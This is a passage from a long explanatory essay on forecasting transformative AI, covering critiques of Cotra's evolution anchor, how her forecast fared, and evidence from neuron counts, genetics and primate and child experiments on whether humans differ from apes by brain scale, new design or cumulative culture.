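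Growth could also speed up, for example if AI systems do more of the research. Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model, and his median date was 2043, ten years earlier than hers. Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms are improving now. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the cheapest models to reach given levels of ability between 2023 and 2025, and finds 16 to 60 times a year. If we replace 3 times a year with 16 and leave physical growth unchanged, we would reach the evolution anchor in 2030.

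### How far off could the total be?

If computation grows exponentially, a large error in the estimate of evolution's total has a fairly small effect on the implied date. Each order of magnitude of error moves the date by about one year if computation grows 10.7-fold a year, and by 1.8 years if it grows 3.6-fold.

The count leaves out the animals' environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that engineers who reran evolution would have to simulate an environment too, though he does not dispute the estimate of brain computation. Cotra expected environments to take much less computation to run than the models that learn in them. That is plausible for a brain-sized model playing a simple game, but the anchor includes only 10,000 operations per second for each worm's nervous system. If simulating each worm's body, food and surroundings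 took a million operations per second, the anchor would rise about a hundredfold, to 10^43.

There is no reliable estimate of this computation. Ahuja and Schmidt list Sempere's correction as an addition of 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and they leave the anchor at 10^41. If the addition is made only once, it is negligible. But if the figures are FLOP per second, they are at least 500 times the worms' 10^25, and the anchor rises to between 5 × 10^43 and at least 4 × 10^45. That would delay the date by roughly three to eight years. The same list includes a much more extreme proposal, to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would take 10^60 FLOP and add 18 to 34 years.

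In a forum discussion of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, one reader replied that the environment need not take a larger share of the computation than it does for the other anchors, since developers might have an AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They also saw that success would defeat the purpose, because the anchor was appealing for being based on what evolution did, and an estimate for a smaller, imagined world would depend on guesses about what evolution could have managed with.

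Observation selection effects may also raise the total. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, allows up to six orders of magnitude for these effects, as if evolution had to run on a million Earths to produce humans on one. Six orders of magnitude would delay the date by 6 to 11 years.

Energy provides an independent check on Cotra's estimate. Erdil estimated that the energy reaching Earth could have supported 10^45 FLOP if every operation used the least energy that physics allows (Landauer's limit). No real organism is that efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the amount of computation a human brain does per unit of energy, and then the amount for the whole body. In a published summary, they report upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate, and using either one would make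 the implied date about a year earlier at most.

Their summary comes from a draft that they warn they may not have fully checked, and the bounds are hard to reproduce from its description. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a brain uses about 20 watts to perform the 10^15 FLOP per second that Cotra estimates. At that efficiency, all the sunlight of the past 600 million years would power more than 10^47 FLOP. A bound near 10^40 requires counting less than a millionth of that energy, so the result depends almost entirely on how one chooses that fraction and is weak support for 10^41.

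Other corrections make the total smaller. Cotra thinks engineers could use less computation than evolution did, partly because they can test directly for the behaviour they want. She didn't lower the anchor, partly because she might have missed computation that would raise the total, such as simulating the DNA of ancestors with hardly any neurons. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn argues for an earlier date. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he would cut the anchor's weight from 10 percent to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

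### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that no correction could make the method work. As Astral Codex Ten summarises his essay, he did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. People could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900, and steady gains in the efficiency of existing machines don't fully explain the change. If brains and AI systems work in different ways, the computation one uses doesn't tell us how much the other needs. This objection applies especially to the evolution anchor, which is like trying to estimate the effort needed to invent the aeroplane by adding up every wingbeat of every insect and bird.

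This was also an argument for shorter timelines. Yudkowsky reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. According to *Bio Anchors*, his own biological comparison put the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. By Cotra's estimates, that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, which is too wide to give a date.

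Defenders of the method reply that comparisons with nature have worked tolerably well elsewhere. Cotra used a brief investigation in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy consumption and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. In the discussion of a later post by Yudkowsky, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one defender relied on this comparison and called the method the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others, though he conceded that the evidence for a steady gap was small and fragile. Christiano also compared only finished products. His results give some support to estimates based on the size of a brain, but they are little evidence about the computation needed to search for a design, which is what the evolution anchor measures.

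In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

### How the forecast fared

Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's report as forecasting a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and puts opinion at the time he wrote between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AGI did not exist then, so he was judging Cotra's forecast against newer forecasts. Cotra's assumptions about growth are easier to check.

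In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rates Cotra's estimates as close on spending and the price of computation, but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that matching a 2012 network took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 70 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected less progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could optimise directly. Alexander reports that later research found the speed of progress varies tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones, where more remains to improve. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

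The defender in Yudkowsky's discussion agrees that Cotra's timelines were too long but gives a different reason, that she left out the acceleration AI causes before it becomes transformative. Alexander replies, in effect, that this acceleration had barely begun, so it cannot explain why effective compute had already grown faster than Cotra expected.

Alexander also sees the record as a partial answer to Yudkowsky. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and no new approach has replaced deep learning. He sees one relevant break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began letting models work for longer on a problem before answering, but he considers it too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. The case for Yudkowsky is that this change raised ability without a matching increase in training computation, the quantity the whole method depends on. The forecast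 also moved by about twenty years when its growth rates were corrected, so it was a poor guide to begin with, even if the correction was easy to make afterwards.

Neither side's argument tests the evolution anchor. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if we keep only a human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. Six years of growth at 10.7 times a year multiplies GPT-3's training computation by about 1.5 million, to around 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP in 2026, which is still more than 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The lifetime anchor has been tested more, since by the same arithmetic developers passed its median around 2024 without producing AGI.

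Indirect evidence suggests that 10^41 FLOP is much too high an estimate of what engineers need. Cotra observes that AlphaStar's entire training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in a second. At evolution's efficiency, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. GPT-3's training equals about 0.03 seconds of evolution, though this comparison overstates engineers' efficiency because GPT-3 learned from the writing of brains that had already evolved. Even with a very large allowance for this, engineers would still be far more efficient than natural selection.

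The anchor is much harder to refute as an upper bound. If someone builds AGI with 10^30 FLOP, the bound will still be true, though 11 orders of magnitude too high to have been very useful. To refute it, developers would have to reach 10^41 effective FLOP and still fail to build AGI. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, they could not reach that level before about 2037.

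## Is the human brain an enlarged ape brain or a new design?

The evolution anchor covers the whole history of nervous systems, but the main argument for short timelines is about the last 1 percent of it. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human brain about 1,500. If evolution got from one to the other mostly by adding more of the same tissue, developers who have built the equivalent of an ape's brain may only need to enlarge it. Scaling up current models may then be enough for AGI. If evolution also needed a new design, developers may need one too.

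### Counting neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to intelligence, since elephants and whales have heavier brains than people do. *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) notes that cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams but behave very differently. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel wanted to know whether brains of the same weight contain the same number of neurons. She recalls in Scientific American that the usual counting method worked properly only in uniform regions and would have taken far too long on a whole large brain.

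Her method, the isotropic fractionator, dissolves the whole brain in detergent. The cells break apart but their nuclei survive, and each cell has one nucleus. Researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in small samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. They then stain the nuclei for a protein found in nearly all neurons to find what share came from neurons. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, the results are comparable to those of careful conventional counts.

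Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons differs between rodents and primates. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, because larger brains also have larger neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size and the power is 1.06. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain 35 times heavier but a primate brain 11 times heavier. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would contain 12 billion neurons. By the primate rule, which she fitted without human data, a brain of that weight should contain 93 billion. The brains of four men contained an average of 86 billion.

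The table compares humans with chimpanzees and elephants. The chimpanzee's total and cortical figures are both estimates, and the total comes from applying the primate rule to a 400-gram brain.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | about 27 billion | about 8 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
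| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in the brain of one adult male elephant. It had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that this concentration is connected with the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which planning and reasoning depend, weighed twice as much as ours but had a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel's team concluded that human cognitive superiority is associated with the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

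That conclusion is partly an adjustment to the data. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel emphasised the total number of neurons and speculated that elephants follow something closer to the rodent rule, which would give them about 23 billion. A later count found 257 billion, which is more than humans have. Humans may not have the most cortical neurons either, because the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion.

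The human neuron count is uncertain too. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the male average, based on four brains. The only other study he found reported an average of 67 billion in five elderly women, while the primate rule predicts about 81 billion for their lighter brains. Neither study found more neurons than an enlarged primate brain should have. Herculano-Houzel reports 16 billion neurons in the cortex, far fewer than the 25 billion the rule predicts. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists cortical averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies, all below the prediction.

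Neuron counts are good evidence that humans did not get their abilities from an unusual density of neurons. But they don't measure how those neurons connect, and Herculano-Houzel acknowledges that differences in arrangement may also matter.

### Sutskever's slope

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from brain sizes in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Mammals lie near one straight line and non-human primates near another with a similar slope, but hominins lie on a clearly steeper line. Sutskever had just argued that pretraining as we know it would end because the supply of text was running out. He took the hominin line as a precedent in biology for a different kind of scaling, and expected AI researchers to find something new to scale as well.

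A steep slope on a log-log plot of brain mass against body mass is weak evidence of a new design. Suppose hominin bodies became 50 percent heavier while their brains became three times as heavy. The slope would be log 3 / log 1.5, or about 2.7. With a slope of 0.75, which is roughly typical of mammals, the brain would have grown by only 36 percent. The steeper slope means that brains grew proportionally much more than bodies, which could have happened with or without a change in how brains worked.

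Herculano-Houzel also distrusts comparisons of brain size to body size. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. When she left the great apes out of the comparison, the human brain was within 10 percent of the size expected for a primate of our weight. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, with unusually large bodies for their brains.

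### Shulman's argument from scale

Shulman set out the enlargement argument in detail in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He relies on Herculano-Houzel's work and treats a human as an ape that uses more computation for learning. In his comparison, a larger brain corresponds to a model with more parameters, and a longer childhood to a longer training run. He said AI models had consistently improved with both, and that several supposedly fundamental limits had disappeared as models grew. One involved Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.

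If the human brain is an enlarged ape brain, a rough calculation suggests a short timeline. Suppose a human has 3.2 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee and spends twice as long learning. A human childhood then takes about six times as much computation as a chimpanzee's. Epoch AI's data imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so it grows sixfold in about nine months. If scale were the only difference, a company that had matched a chimpanzee could match a human with its next model.

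But a factor of six is small by the standards of AI, and it doesn't normally produce a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. Either there is a threshold between the two, or something besides scale contributed. Herculano-Houzel expects ability to grow faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and perhaps to jump at some critical point. Shulman argues that language and technology gave each brain much more to learn, which made further enlargement more valuable. This argument is partly about culture, and a model trained on human writing already has access to much of what culture has accumulated.

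### Why other animals did not scale up

Patel asked Shulman why, if enlarging the brain works so well, other social animals had not also evolved larger brains. Shulman replied that natural selection does not favor traits for their future benefits, and that for most animals the immediate disadvantages of a larger brain outweigh the immediate benefits.

His main example is the disadvantage of a long childhood. A small mammal or lizard might have a 50 percent chance of dying every three months. If it learns for three months before using what it has learned, half of its kind survive to benefit. If it learns for thirty months, it has to survive ten such periods, so its chance of surviving to benefit is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten times as much learning cuts the number of animals that benefit by a factor of 512. Selection will favour the short childhood unless the extra learning makes each survivor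 512 times as successful.

The result depends heavily on the death rate. With a 1 percent chance of dying in each period, 90 percent of the animals would survive all ten periods, so a long childhood would carry little risk. This is why Shulman thinks it matters that our ancestors were large, long-lived animals living in groups.

Unlike an animal, an AI model does not risk being killed by a predator while it is still learning, and ten times as much training costs its developer about ten times as much money. Shulman adds that animals are badly undertrained by the standards of AI. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind published in 2022, a language model makes the best use of its computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the ideal training set is 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person takes in about 6 billion tokens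 of language by the age of 30, and at that rate would need ten million years to reach the ideal total. Shulman infers that short lives held animals back. He acknowledges that the figure also shows how much more efficiently brains learn from language than these models do.

Larger brains also need more energy. The human brain accounts for 2 percent of the body's mass and about 20 percent of its energy use. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that each neuron needs a roughly fixed amount of energy, so extra neurons require extra food. Yong (2012), in *Q*, describes work by Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, who concluded that apes could not eat enough to support larger brains. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons and, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, already spends around eight hours a day eating. Cooking may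 have removed this limit for hominins, since cooked food yields more calories and is easier to digest.

Larger-brained species also mature later and have fewer young, according to evidence reviewed in *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's own analysis, primate lineages with higher estimated intelligence did not last as long, and the largest rise in intelligence came after our lineage separated from that of gorillas. But the paper estimated the intelligence of extinct species from brain volume, so the result doesn't show whether greater volume made hominins intelligent.

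Shulman argues that the balance between a larger brain's benefits and its energy use was close even for humans, who also had to spend energy on muscles and on fighting disease. Among living people, the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3. From this he estimates that doubling brain size would raise ability by about two standard deviations and use another fifth of the body's energy.

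Shulman's estimate weakens his main argument. By the same reasoning, tripling an ape's brain would add only about three standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average person and an exceptionally able one. The difference between apes and humans seems much greater. Herculano-Houzel warns against assuming that what holds between species also holds between individuals of one species. If she is right, the estimate is unreliable; otherwise, size can explain only part of the human advantage.

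His reply to Patel is stronger than this estimate. Larger brains have serious drawbacks, which explain why few lineages evolved them, so the scarcity of human-like animals is not good evidence that enlargement fails. His argument doesn't show how much enlargement can achieve by itself.

### Cannell's forecast

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, turned the enlargement argument into a forecast with a date. He proposed that the ability of a flexible, efficient brain or neural network is roughly proportional to the computation it performs while learning:

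P = C × T

Here *C* is the computation in each step and *T* is the number of steps. For a human, he takes about 10^14 synapses operating up to 100 times a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. The product is 10^25 operations, ten times Cotra's estimate for the same period. These are some of the systems he ranked:

| System | Operations while learning | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Simple movement and feeding |
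| Honey bee | 10^17 | Navigation and foraging |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Hunting and play |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tool use and planning |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Playing the video game Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

The pilot whale is an apparent exception, and Cannell gives several reasons why it did not become a second technological species. It matures faster than a human, and the open ocean offers little to learn from and few uses for tools. Its brain is also small for its body and uses a relatively small share of its energy. The brain could therefore have grown large without strong selection for intelligence.

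Cannell extrapolated trends in training computation and expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave AGI a 75 percent chance of arriving by 2032. He did not think enlarging existing models would be enough, but he expected researchers to find the missing algorithms quickly once they had enough computing power to test them.

As of October 2026, Cannell's window for human-level AI has only just opened. Computation has grown much as he expected, or somewhat faster. If we start from GPT-3 in 2020 and apply Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.6 times a year for physical computation, the largest training runs passed 10^25 operations in about 2023 and are now above 5 × 10^26. His forecast of human-level language ability by 2024, give or take three years, has also held up well. The best models can now solve research problems in mathematics and write software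 for hours at a time. But people still direct the models' work and often have to intervene in longer projects, and no model can do all or nearly all of the cognitive work that people can.

So human-scale computation was not enough for AGI when developers first reached it. Cannell treated computation as a limit on what is possible and expected AGI to become more likely as training went well beyond 10^25 operations, so this does not refute him. At the same growth rate, the largest runs would use about 10^30 operations by 2032, or 100,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. If there were still no AGI by then, his model would be hard to defend.

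A problem with the model is that its condition "flexible and efficient" has to cover so much. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.0 times a year, better algorithms were worth about a 700-fold increase in computation over six years. Better design has therefore contributed nearly as much to recent AI progress as more computation has. If so, it is risky to assume that design made no difference between apes and humans.

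### Evidence of reorganisation

Some neuroscientists think hominin brains changed in organisation as well as size. According to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway considers reorganisation at least as important as growth. The usual example is the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and about 10 percent in small primates.

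The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann produced these percentages in the early twentieth century, and later results have been less favourable. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports a study by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others that found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons in humans. The two findings are compatible, because a region can take up more space without containing a larger share of the neurons. The extra space might hold more connections, which a count of cell nuclei would not detect.

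The human brain may also differ in its cells. Large spindle-shaped cells called von Economo neurons are much more numerous in humans than in apes. They once seemed unique to apes and humans, but researchers later found them in whales and elephants. In 2013 Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. The mice learned several tasks faster, and their synapses strengthened more readily. Human cells may therefore do something that mouse cells do not, but a comparison with mice cannot show that the difference arose after our split from chimpanzees.

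The human brain shows little sign of new parts at a coarser scale. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* notes that primates share almost all their brain structures and cell types with mice, although species differ substantially. If hominins evolved a new design, it was probably in the wiring or behaviour of existing cells.

Several genes found only in the human lineage affect the growth of the cortex. *ARHGAP11B* is an altered partial copy of an older gene. When Heide and colleagues inserted it into marmosets in 2020, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. The *NOTCH2NL* genes, which also arose by duplication, help the cells that generate neurons multiply for longer. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment drove brain growth in monkeys, apes and humans.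 All of this fits enlargement at least as well as a new design. *SRGAP2C* is a better candidate for a change in design, because in mice it makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number.

### A single mutation for grammar

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky, in *Why Only Us* (2016), argue that one small change gave humans a new mental operation, which they call Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to something else, and so on without limit. For example, it combines "the" with "dog", then "chased" with "the dog". Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge could not have evolved gradually because it has no partial form. They suggest that a minor rewiring of the brain produced it in one individual, probably within the last 200,000 years. That person would have had nobody to talk to but would have benefited from better-organised thought.

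Critics reply that useful intermediate stages are easy to imagine. Someone who can join two words, but cannot join the pair to a third, has a limited grammar that is still better than none. An operation that looks simple on paper might also require many genetic changes before a brain can perform it. De Boer and colleagues modelled the hypothesis mathematically in 2020 and found that a mutation with a huge benefit would be much more likely to spread than one with a moderate benefit, but that such mutations are so rare that several moderate ones, accumulated over time, are the more likely explanation.

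Cannell argued that GPT-3, which came largely from scaling up earlier language models, should make us doubt that language needs a complex new brain architecture. Language models learned grammar without anyone building Merge into them, which shows that a general learner can acquire it. But they learned from sentences written by people who already had grammar, so their success doesn't show that a general learner would invent it.

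### The search for a genetic switch

The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed a similar but later switch. Art, ornaments and more varied tools became much more common after about 50,000 years ago, and he attributed this to a mutation affecting the brain, perhaps one that made conceptual language possible. For a time, *FOXP2* was the best candidate. People with a damaged copy struggle with grammar but can otherwise have normal intelligence. In 2002 Svante Pääbo and colleagues found that the gene's protein had barely changed between mice and chimpanzees, but had changed twice on the human lineage.

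Neanderthals had both changes. Pääbo's group later found a third, which affects when and where the gene is active. Almost all living people have this third change, but Neanderthals lacked it. The geneticist David Reich and his colleagues then tested whether this gene, or any other, could have been the genetic switch Klein proposed.

The test relies on a side effect of natural selection. If a new mutation is so useful that it spreads to everyone, all living people's copies of that stretch of DNA descend from the first carrier's copy, so their common ancestor must be no older than the mutation. Geneticists can estimate that ancestor's age by counting the small differences that have accumulated between the copies.

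The most recent ancestor from whom all living people inherited *FOXP2* lived more than a million years ago. In the rest of the genome they surveyed, Reich's group found no place where all living people share an ancestor more recent than about 400,000 years ago, except the Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA, which are each inherited from one parent. They also found that the ancestors of the San of southern Africa had largely separated from other populations more than 100,000 years ago. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago should therefore be common in some populations and rare in others, but all human populations have full language.

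This is strong evidence against Klein's date, and it leaves little room for Berwick and Chomsky's. Reich does not completely rule out a switch, because his group had to omit a small part of the genome that is hard to study. He thinks it more likely that many existing variants each became somewhat more common in response to new ways of living, which would not have required any single mutation to appear first.

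The test would not detect a decisive mutation from two million years ago, because every copy in the population could have descended from the first carrier and then had ample time to diversify. Reich's results are evidence against a recent mutation of this kind within *Homo sapiens*, but they provide much less evidence about the 5 million years or more of hominin evolution that came before.

### Do few genetic changes mean a simple change in the algorithm?

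Cannell argues that hominins had too little time to evolve a major new architecture, so selection could adjust only a few settings of the primate brain, such as its size and the length of childhood. Developmental biology offers some support. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, human brain size results mainly from extending the fast growth of the fetal brain into early infancy, through changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. Selection can also enlarge brains quickly. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) compared guppies bred for large or small brains. The lines differed by more than 15 percent in relative brain mass, with matching differences in their numbers of neurons.

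Nobody knows how many genetic changes produced the difference between ape and human minds. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single DNA letters. Most of these differences probably do nothing, but geneticists cannot yet pick out all the ones that matter. Reich lists about 100,000 places in the genome where nearly all living people differ from Neanderthals, and researchers understand the effects of very few.

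Even a short list of mutations would not prove that the change was simple to engineer. Reich mentions that five genetic changes are enough to turn the tiny ears of teosinte, a wild grass, into large cobs of maize. So few are enough because the plant can already build an ear, and the genes only have to alter how it does so. Similarly, a small mutation could extend brain growth in an ape because the ape already has a program for growing a brain, but an engineer without that program would have to write it first.

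A small change can still be hard to find. The core of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, fits in a few hundred lines of code, but researchers published it only in 2017, after decades of work on neural networks. If hominins evolved an equally compact improvement in how brains learn, AI researchers could not infer from the small size of the genetic change what the improvement was or whether their models already have it.

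## Was it culture rather than individual intelligence that set humans apart?

The decisive change may instead have been in how much people learned from one another, which the genetic evidence does not rule out. *Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as ours long before anyone farmed or wrote, so most of the knowledge that separates an engineer from an Ice Age hunter accumulated outside the genes. In this process, which researchers call cumulative culture, people pass knowledge on and improve it over generations, until it includes things no individual could have invented alone. If this is what set humans apart, comparing an educated adult with an ape exaggerates how much the brain had to change.

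The best-known defender of this view is Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, he argues that humans are smart because they share information across communities and generations. He thinks the need to acquire, store and organise this information drove the threefold growth of the human brain over the past two million years. He also thinks culture came early enough to shape the rest of the body. For example, people have much smaller stomachs than expected for a primate of our size, which he attributes to cooking.

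Henrich often cites the example of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. They lived largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removed most of the danger. The explorers apparently skipped some of the steps and grew weaker even though they had plenty to eat. Both died, while their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

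The explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, so the difference between them was what they knew. But comparing groups with the same kind of brain cannot show how much the brain matters. To find that out, researchers have to compare other animals with people, preferably people who have not yet absorbed much culture.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but could not yet read. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while its hiding place moved, or using a stick to reach it. The other six were social, such as following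 someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task. If evolution instead gave people special skills for learning from others, the children should have been ahead only on the social tasks. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
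|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The largest difference was in social learning, where participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward, by 74 percent to 23 percent.

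This is strong evidence that toddlers are unusually good at learning from people, but weaker evidence that they are otherwise no more intelligent than chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers' brains still had many years to develop. The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes.

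The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, all except the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to general reasoning than to a special talent for culture.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Good social learners can keep a tradition alive without improving it. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on how improvements accumulate. It used a box in which each solution depended on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The children received stickers,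 while the chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys received carrot, then apple, then grapes.

The children, who were three or four years old, worked in eight groups. After two and a half hours, 15 of the 35 had reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did in 53 hours. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box, but this did not help the others much.

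The children also gave each other instructions, such as which button to push, 23 times, and handed over stickers they had won 215 times. The researchers saw no such instruction or voluntary giving among the chimpanzees or capuchins. The next table shows how many children at each level received help or mostly copied what they had just seen.

| Highest stage solved | Children | Received instruction | Mostly copied | Received stickers | None of these |
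|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. But they did not control which children received help, and children who took more interest in the box may have attracted more help. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) tested 35 children on the same box, one at a time for 20 minutes each, and found that children could reach the last stage with nobody to copy. Some of the difference between children and chimpanzees may therefore come from individual problem-solving rather than culture.

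Reindl and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two definitions of cumulative culture. Some researchers count any trait that improves through repeated innovation and copying. By this definition, homing pigeons have cumulative culture, because pairs of birds found better routes when experimenters kept replacing one member with a newcomer. Other researchers also require that no individual could have invented the result alone, and this stricter kind of culture was the one supposed to be uniquely human.

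### Bees and chimpanzees that learned what they could not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 tested part of the stricter definition by checking whether animals can learn from each other something they fail to work out for themselves.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, hid sugar solution in a small box. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, a step that was unrewarded, and then push a red tab. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the researchers had to put a temporary reward behind the blue tab to teach the first bees. But when 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained one, five learned the whole sequence without receiving a reward for the first step.

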